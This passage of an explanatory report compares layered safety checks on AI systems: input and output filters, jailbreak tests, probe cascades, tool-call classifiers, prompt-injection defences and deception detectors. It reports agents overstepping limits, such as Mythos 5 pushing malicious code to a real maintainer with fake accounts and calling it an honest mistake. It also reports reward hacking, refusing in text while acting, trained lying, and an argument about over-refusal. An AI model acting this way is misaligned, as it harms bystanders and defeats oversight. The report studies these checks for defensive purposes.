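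Hu and colleagues also replayed two days of real traffic, 150,454 inputs, to compare filtering both requests and answers with filtering answers only. In counts derived from their percentages, removing the request filter reduced the number of blocked turns from 224 to 172. Of the 52 turns released, 38 had harmless prompts. The number of harmful answers shown rose from about 118 to 120, a difference too small to confirm that the trade is as good as it looks. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations, so all the harm labels are automatic. The replay had no relevance labels, so it can't measure how useful the answers were.

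Filtering only the answers is much riskier with a model that rarely refuses. The small model that Cognetti and Krishnamachari protected answered most harmful prompts when it had no filter, and of 40 such answers they checked by hand, 34 were harmful. An answer filter on that model would have to catch most of the harm by itself.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment also shows that the effect of changing a threshold can easily be mistaken for the benefit of a second check. Their two-stage version answered 40 harmful prompts and left 10 harmless ones unanswered, but it also raised the score needed to block a request from 0.5 to 0.9. Raising the threshold without adding a review would have left 47 harmful prompts answered and 4 harmless ones unanswered, so the review stopped answers to seven harmful prompts and six harmless ones. When they tuned both designs to refuse the same share of harmless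 prompts, the two-stage version was slightly better on the tuning data but not consistently better on held-out data.

The results from Microsoft and Goodfire have other limits. Annotators wrote the main set of prompts by hand and made about half of them harmful, so the exposure figures don't predict exposure in a real service. Each conversation has one turn, so the results don't cover attacks that build up gradually. The team also measured the delay from individual components but not a user's total delay, which could rule out filtering answers in some products.

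### Rewriting flagged answers

Hu and colleagues tested whether a second model could recover any useful content from a flagged answer. Probes classify the prompt by subject and by whether it calls for a rewritten answer or a refusal. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then writes the replacement.

Of the 120 flagged answers in the main test, the system sent 37 for rewriting and 83 for refusal. The filter passed 117 of the replacements, and human reviewers judged all of them safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, slightly higher than with no filter, because the replacements included safe versions of harmful answers. On ToxicChat, it rose from 92.55% to 95.99%.

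Harmful exposure stayed at 2.40%, and the same 30 harmful answers got through. The rewriter never receives answers that the filter missed, so rewriting can't help an operator meet a lower ceiling on harmful exposure.

About 70% of the recovered turns were refusals that mentioned the user's subject, which is better than a stock notice but far from a full answer. Some replacements were worse than the originals. For example, when one prompt claimed that Hindus are unintelligent, the model explained why the claim was false, but the filter flagged that answer and the system replaced it with a short refusal suggesting an evidence-based discussion. The original and the replacement get the same usefulness score. On ToxicChat, a language model judge classified 31 of 146 supposed rewrites as refusals in effect.

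Choosing between a rewrite and a refusal can take longer than writing the replacement. When language models made the choice, producing a replacement took 13.8 seconds on average. With probes, it took 0.47 seconds, and the results were about as good. Averaged over all turns, the probe method adds 0.045 seconds per turn, not counting the time to write the original answer or run the filter.

### Filters at both ends, under attack

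*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested known jailbreaks, which the placement study did not include, on complete systems with one filter on requests and another on answers. It started from 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. The table shows four of the six filters tested. The attack figures are for eight kinds of jailbreak aimed at GPT-4 Turbo, an older model.

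| Filter | Jailbreak requests flagged, by kind of attack | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1–100% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39–100% | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3, asked to judge the text | 93–100% | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt, so its detection rates are meaningless here. The reasoning model o3 caught nearly all the attacks but flagged one harmless prompt in seven. The harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed, so the false-positive rate would be lower in ordinary use.

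The second filter helped most when an attack disguised the request. For jailbreaks written as program code, OpenAI's service flagged 1% of requests and 53% of answers, and Llama Guard flagged 39% of requests and 77% of answers. For an attack that escalates over several turns, Llama Guard flagged 96% of requests and 14% of answers. The other 86% of answers include refusals, which contained nothing harmful to flag, so they were not all misses.

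Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tested can be detected by at least one filter. An operator doesn't know in advance which filter will detect a given jailbreak, and running all six would block everything any of them flags, including every harmless prompt that PromptGuard rejects. Most of the attacks also weren't designed to get past filters.

### How often two checks miss the same case

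A second check prevents harm only when it catches something the first one missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks on the same input. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of harmful cases, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each check misses 10%, this becomes

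$$0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

If two checks each miss 10% and are independent ($\rho = 0$), together they miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. The second check then removes almost half of what the first one missed, but an operator who assumed independence would expect it to remove nine tenths.

The same formula applies to false positives. Suppose each check also flags 1% of harmless cases, with the same correlation. The combined false positive rate then depends on whether the system blocks when either check flags a case or only when both do.

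| Rule | Correlation | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 0 | 1% | 1.99% |
| Block if either flags | 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% |
| Block only if both flag | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Block only if both flag | 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.50% |

A simple cascade follows the second rule, since both stages must flag an exchange before the system acts on it. If the first stage passes a harmful exchange, the second stage never checks it.

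The placement study reports enough data to calculate how strongly the misses from filtering requests and filtering answers are correlated. In its main test, filtering requests let through 16 of the 46 harmful answers and filtering answers let through 30. Twelve got past both checks, compared with about 10 if the misses had been independent, which is a correlation of about 0.15. On ToxicChat, 11 got past both, compared with an expected 7 or 8, which is a correlation of about 0.23. Both correlations are low given that the same filter did both checks, probably because it read different text in each. However, the counts are small, and nobody was trying to get past both checks at once.

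Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly safety-trained model from 2023, and ran an automated attack designed for each safeguard in turn. The guard model blocked almost everything. The others tended to fail on the same harmful requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But two separate runs of the attack against the model with no safeguard also had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. Adjusting for how hard each request was to get answered reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

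These correlations can't go into the formula, because the attack generated a different prompt for each safeguard and the formula applies only when both checks judge the same prompt. Neither kind of correlation predicts what happens when somebody attacks the assembled system, where one safeguard may change the text that the next receives. Estimates from separate tests predicted that the full set of safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

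Seven safeguards also gave little more protection than the best one alone. The guard model cut successful attacks from 74% to 3%, one other safeguard cut them to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. A probe on the middle layer blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of those optimised against it. Even the guard model let through 19% of attacks when the researchers switched to another kind. An operator therefore has to attack the whole system in more than one way to find out how much protection it gives.

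### What a cascade costs

If the two stages of a cascade cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and a share $e$ of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues built one at Anthropic with a first classifier about a third the price of the second, and about 10% of traffic escalated. Taking the second classifier's price as 1, the cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

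The first stage runs on every exchange, so it contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77% of it. Halving that contribution would cut the total by 38%, while halving the escalation rate would cut it by 12%.

By this arithmetic, a cascade cuts compute by a factor of 2.3 compared with running the second classifier on everything. The team reported a 5.4-fold reduction from its earlier exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second classifier, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

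Using a probe as the first stage brings $c_1$ near zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, total compute then falls from 0.433 to 0.055, a nearly eightfold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues measured a roughly eightfold reduction when they replaced the first classifier with a probe.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one are flagged immediately, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Sending more prompts to Flash reduced the error up to a point, after which Flash's own mistakes increased it. The margins of error overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established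 than the gain in accuracy. The cascade also can't correct the probe's most confident false positives, because those prompts never reach Flash.

### Anthropic's production cascade

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production, to stop questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sends every suspicious exchange to a second opinion. A linear probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

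$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Because these are scores instead of yes-or-no votes, a strong score from one check can outweigh a weak score from the other. With made-up numbers, a probe score of +3 and a classifier score of −1 combine to +1.2, while a probe score of +1 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.8. If the system blocked anything above zero, it would block the first exchange and pass the second, even though the two scores have opposite signs in both.

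The team had first tested such combinations on the same recorded attacks as the probe alone. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers of different sizes helped much less. The two external classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the Haiku classifier did, which suggests that the probe's errors were more independent.

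All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what they read. An external classifier interprets the text with its own weights, and two classifiers from one company with the same training are likely to fail on the same disguises. The probe reads the protected model's internal representation of the text. If the model has decoded a disguised question in order to answer it, the probe may detect the harm even when an external classifier doesn't. Anthropic adds that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its answers. That may hold for the people in its tests, but the probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked with full knowledge of its workings caught nothing. The ranking comparison covers all scores, not just misses, so it can't supply a value of $\rho$ for the formula.

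During December 2025 the system scored real traffic without blocking it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% based on the final score. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 refused, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. If the probe alone had decided refusals at that threshold, it would have blocked too many exchanges for the product to be usable. The 500 refusals include any requests that were harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%.

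Paid attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no attack that worked on all eight forbidden questions. The table compares the system with the three before it, with computation measured relative to the oldest.

| System | Protected model | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Traffic refused |
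|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

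The reduction in compute is large and matches the arithmetic, but the improvement in robustness over the earlier cascade is much less certain. If the newest system and the cascade were equally vulnerable, and their six vulnerabilities had fallen at random across the queries, the newest system would have had at most one about half the time. The same calculation against the oldest system gives about 15%. The newest system also refused more traffic than the cascade, 500 exchanges per million instead of 360.

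The rows differ in more than design. The later two systems use classifiers built on a newer model. Before testing them, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes to the test probably made the attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than they look in the table. The refusal rates for the first three systems come from their first week in use, when they were blocking requests, and the last comes from the silent trial.

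The paid programme also missed universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, which outside experts found using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, only a potential narrow one.

Nor does the 0.05% refusal rate carry over to other subjects, such as cybersecurity, where Anthropic accepted more false positives for Claude Fable 5.

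## Agents: judging an action before it takes effect

The filters compared so far judge text that someone will read, and an operator can hold that text back until the check has finished. But an agent may make dozens of tool calls before it writes an answer, and each call takes effect, and can cause harm, as soon as the application runs it. In the mailbox example, a filter on the assistant's closing message would check "I've cleared out the old records" only after the records were gone.

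Sometimes no single step looks harmful. The assistant may open the customer list, copy it into a file called "notes", and later email "notes" to an outside address. The email looks ordinary if the check doesn't include the first two steps.

An agent also reads text written by strangers, so a filter on the manager's request can miss an instruction planted in an email. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

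### Refusing in words and refusing in tool calls

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025) found that models which refused harmful requests as chatbots often carried them out when they controlled a web browser. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63, though both models are now obsolete.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models for responses that refuse in the text while a tool call carries out the forbidden action. All six produced some, and 219 such cases remained when the standing instructions stressed safety. A filter that read only the text would have classified each of them as a successful refusal.

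The most detailed evidence comes from an accident during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI gave several of them a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5 were off.

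XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts the worst run. Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that the target system got its software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

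### What Mythos 5 said when asked

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. When a run grows too long for a model's input, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with a program simulating its tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

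With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition therefore changed its actions far more than the added facts did, even though those facts had changed its answers.

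Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Only Opus 5.5 did not. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common such attacks are.

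| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
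| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The attack rates in the last two rows are the same but mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might carry out an easier one. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. XenoSpectrum notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models behaved well. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognised they were being tested.

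### A judgment that does not govern the action

A model can correctly judge that an action is harmful and still take it, so a developer can't infer much about what the model will do from its answer. Liao found a similar fault in NeMo Guardrails, where a detector returned the right result but no code connected it to the decision to block. In an agent, the missing connection is inside the model, where nobody can simply add it.

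An operator could build the connection outside the model. Before each risky call, software would prompt the model to judge whether the call is harmful and block it if the answer is yes. With enough evidence in its context, Mythos 5 would have judged the call harmful, and the software would have stopped the attack. But the original run lacked that added evidence, and without it the model usually did not judge the call harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, though the evidence did not support this. Using a different model for the check, one that hasn't spent hours working on the task, would be safer.

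The separate model should probably not read the agent's explanations either. The AISI team listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers keep such files too. The team calls this motivated reasoning and suspects that training that rewards finishing tasks causes it, but the evidence for that cause is indirect. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have let Mythos 5's behaviour through because the model had justified it in its reasoning.

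A monitor would also not always find explicit reasoning about harm, which appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

### Permission rules in ordinary code

The simplest check on an action is a program that compares the tool call with a list of rules. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with this kind of check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls that only read or search files run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the developer can review and undo them later. Users can add their own rules.

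Such a rule takes almost no computation to apply and gives the same result every time, and no argument can change that result. But it usually checks the form of a command, not its effect. A rule that permits Python, a programming language, permits any program the agent writes in it, including one that deletes the whole project. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside. This matters because by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules for shell commands, many of which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes as equivalent to allowing any command.

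In the mailbox example, a rule could archive every message the agent tries to delete, so that someone can reverse a mistake. Another rule could look up each message's customer in the lawyers' register and block the deletion of anything under a legal hold. Of the checks discussed here, only this one tests for the legal hold, which is what makes the deletion harmful. The firm would have to connect the register to the gateway and reliably match messages to customers, which is tedious but doesn't require AI.

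A rule requiring a person to approve large deletions would help less than it seems, because the approver is the office manager, who doesn't know about the hold.

### A classifier on each tool call

In auto mode, calls that no rule settles go to a classifier. The classifier is a second language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't argue for its own actions, and the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain planted instructions. Anthropic tested a version that kept the agent's text and the tool results, and it performed worse on actions that overstepped the user's request. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

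Reading the earlier calls lets the classifier catch some harm that builds up over several steps. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier is meant to judge what the program does. When one agent hands work to another, the second receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so auto mode runs the classifier at the handoff and again when the result comes back.

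The classifier has two stages. The first outputs a single yes-or-no token and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons in writing about the calls the first flagged.

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

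The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses, as expected, because the system blocks a call only if both stages flag it. An action is "overeager" when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent making 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one being wrongly blocked if errors were independent. Auto mode makes such errors less disruptive by giving the agent a reason for each refusal, so that it can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

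One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the mailbox case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent picked branches by matching a pattern and tried to delete them from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only local copies. The same reasoning applies to "Clear out the old customer records", where the assistant chose both the 2020 cutoff and the deletion.

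The classifier might still let the deletion through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. "Clear out" is the sort of phrase that could cause this mistake. If the classifier does block the call, the assistant may ask the manager, who replies "yes, delete everything before 2020". That reply authorises the deletion, so there is no longer a reason for the classifier to block it.

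Stripping out tool results can also hide facts the classifier needs. If the assistant had fetched an email from the lawyers about the hold, the classifier would not see it. Anthropic has since used software to give the classifier selected facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A firm could supply the hold status of each message in the same way.

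### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, after comparing it with the usual practice of prompting the user to approve each command. Users approve 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

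The testers worked in an unfamiliar setup built for the study, and people may take more care with their own projects. In this study, though, tired reviewers added little to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and people caught only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed between modes.

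Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

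Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra checks. Automatic review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. With full access, 19% of attempts succeeded, compared with 5.8% with automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that review.

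Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Rules about where information may flow

A classifier estimates whether an action looks like the result of an injection. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, instead built a system, CaMeL, in which planted text cannot add an action at all. It separates planning from reading:

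1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts the values the program needs. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy written in code.

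Suppose a message in the mailbox tells the assistant to forward all customer records to an outside address before deleting them. The planning model never reads that message, so its program has no forwarding step. The message might fool the second model, but that model can only return a wrong value. This could still do damage. For example, an email with a false date might put the wrong message on the deletion list, unless the policy accepts dates only from the mail server.

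This protection makes the agent less capable. On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for testing agents against planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design makes some loss unavoidable, because CaMeL writes its plan before reading anything and so handles requests like "do whatever Ana's email asks" poorly.

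CaMeL also does not prevent the original mistake. The instruction to "Clear out" comes from the manager, whom the system trusts, so a program that deletes everything before 2020 satisfies every rule about information flow. To block the deletion, the policy would have to include the legal hold.

### Probes and monitors during the run

An operator with access to the model's activations can also check an agent while it works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire ran three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

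When the models cheated, their activations contained a signal that was also strong in ordinary internet text about gaming a metric. Probes trained to detect this signal caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a run partway through.

Reward hacking was so common in these tests that even a mediocre probe would have been right most of the time. An operator who wants to pause an office assistant needs to know the false-positive rate on ordinary office work, where reward hacking may be much rarer.

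The probe would also be the wrong tool for catching the deletion of the customer records. The assistant isn't cheating in that case, and it may internally represent the deletion as just what the manager asked for. A probe is better suited to Mythos 5's attack because it doesn't depend on the excuses in the written reasoning, but we don't know whether it would have flagged that run.

OpenAI combines several kinds of monitor on its own staff's and agents' traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes that read activations (layer 0), a model that reviews the traffic (layer 1), an agent that investigates (layer 2), and an automated investigation (layer 3), after which people respond. A check protects only the traffic it is attached to. OpenAI says its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI company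 Hugging Face's systems in July, but the monitor wasn't running (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026).

Some protections don't require judging an agent's actions. An agent that can't reach the outside world can't attack a stranger's project, whatever it believes about the stranger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts containment in isolated environments first for models still in research, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

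### Does refusal training turn agents against their users?

If a model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out, a developer might train it to refuse more firmly. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simeon_c (2026) argues that this can make agents worse. According to simeon_c, a model has to be extremely suspicious of anything near the forbidden subject to withstand persistent, skilled attempts to misuse it, so it treats honest users who work near that subject as threats. The post was prompted by an incident in which agents in effect refused to obey simeon_c's cofounder.

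The post recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards, both those trained into the model and the external filters, while helping defenders adopt AI quickly. For biological weapons, it recommends keeping the external classifiers and removing the trained-in safeguards. simeon_c concedes that unskilled attackers would gain more hacking ability, and calls for experiments before anyone makes the change.

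The argument relies heavily on recent incidents clustering around cybersecurity. That is weak evidence, because cybersecurity tests give agents hacking tools and hard goals, and AISI's also gave them internet access. We would expect most incidents to involve cybersecurity even if refusal training had no such effect.

AISI's findings also fit a different explanation, that Mythos 5 was too eager to finish its task. It attacked bystanders to do so, while a model made too wary of cyberattacks should have been quicker to stop. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers for every model in its follow-up tests, so a live filter can't have provoked the attacks there. simeon_c's claim is about agents acting against their own users, and these findings don't refute it. A model that is too eager to finish some tasks could still be too suspicious of the people who set others.

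One proposed experiment could help separate the explanations. It would give models tasks ranging from nearly cybersecurity to plainly unrelated, and measure how often they act against the user. simeon_c predicts that this rate will rise steeply close to the forbidden subject. The tasks would have to be equally difficult and offer the same tools, or the result would have the same flaw as the clustering. A weaker proposal is to remove the trained-in safeguards if more than half of recent serious cyber incidents involved closed models. That measure leaves out every attack the safeguards prevented.

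If the argument is right, it favours external checks over trained refusal, although simeon_c suspects that filters can do some of the same damage. A filter that ends an agent's run gives the agent a reason to avoid or resist the filter. Auto mode's refusals don't end the run, which partly addresses this worry but also gives a persistent agent more chances to get an action through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of slipping past the classifier, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 43%. Mythos 5 did try again after a human reviewer had objected to its code. For irreversible actions, such as deleting the customer records, an operator may do better to stop the run at the first refusal and ask someone who knows about the lawsuit.

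## Deception: judging a model that may hide what it is doing

A manager asks an AI assistant to clear out old records, and the assistant also deletes a message showing that it once sent a customer the wrong file. Unlike an assistant that deletes too many records by mistake, this one has a reason to hide what it did. The manager's request is innocent, the closing message, "I've cleared out the old records", is true, and the chain of thought calls the deletion routine tidying. If the operator asks for a harm judgment, the same model writes it, so the judgment may be misleading too.

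Two kinds of evidence don't depend on the model's account of what it did. The application's log shows which message the assistant deleted, though someone still has to work out why that message mattered. The model's activations may also contain information missing from its output, and much of the research on deception tries to read that information.

### What counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest errors and false statements that aren't meant to mislead.

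Developers need labelled examples of deception to test a detector, and Smith and colleagues argue that good ones barely exist. One difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. A poker player bluffs strategically, because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, whatever its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting more from habit, like the dog.

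Role-play also makes deception hard to judge. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The test counts this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction.

A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept to that identity when questioned. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been a mistake rather than a deception.

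Many researchers therefore look for lies, meaning statements the model itself represents as false. They still have to show what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine endings, so it was acting on a belief it denied. The version built on Qwen 3.6 acted on its trained belief in 78% of such indirect tests.

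### Apollo Research's probe and later tests

In 2025 Apollo Research trained a linear probe to detect deception. The training data paired simple factual statements with instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive. The probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of instruction using the model's activations on the last few tokens of each unfinished statement. In use, it averages its scores over the whole response. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B.

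Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold incorrectly, because it pooled the scores of individual tokens without first averaging them within each response. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a set of role-playing prompts from 96% to 73.2%. Apollo had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could change recall greatly.

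Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lie, then showed that such probes transfer poorly. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran seven kinds of probe on four of the Liars' Bench test sets in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. The table shows results for a linear probe that reads a layer about two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1. The last two columns give the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 50%.

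| What the model lies about | Lies flagged | AUROC | AUROC of a probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI, when told to convince the user | 99% | 84% | 100% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 10% | 56% | 100% |
| The answer to a question that could help someone do harm | 76% | 31% | 82% |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0% | 13% | 95% |

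In the third row, the probe flags three quarters of the lies, but it tends to score honest answers even higher, so its flags are worse than useless. In the last row, it almost always scores honest answers above lies. The final column shows that the activations usually contain a usable signal, at least when the software asks the model afterwards whether it was deceptive and reads the activations at that point. But a probe trained on one kind of lie often can't detect another, and a developer can't collect examples of a kind of lie that nobody has noticed yet.

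Cooney and colleagues compared lies a model was prompted to tell with lies it was trained to tell. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 50% on this measure.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 85% | 52% |
| A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
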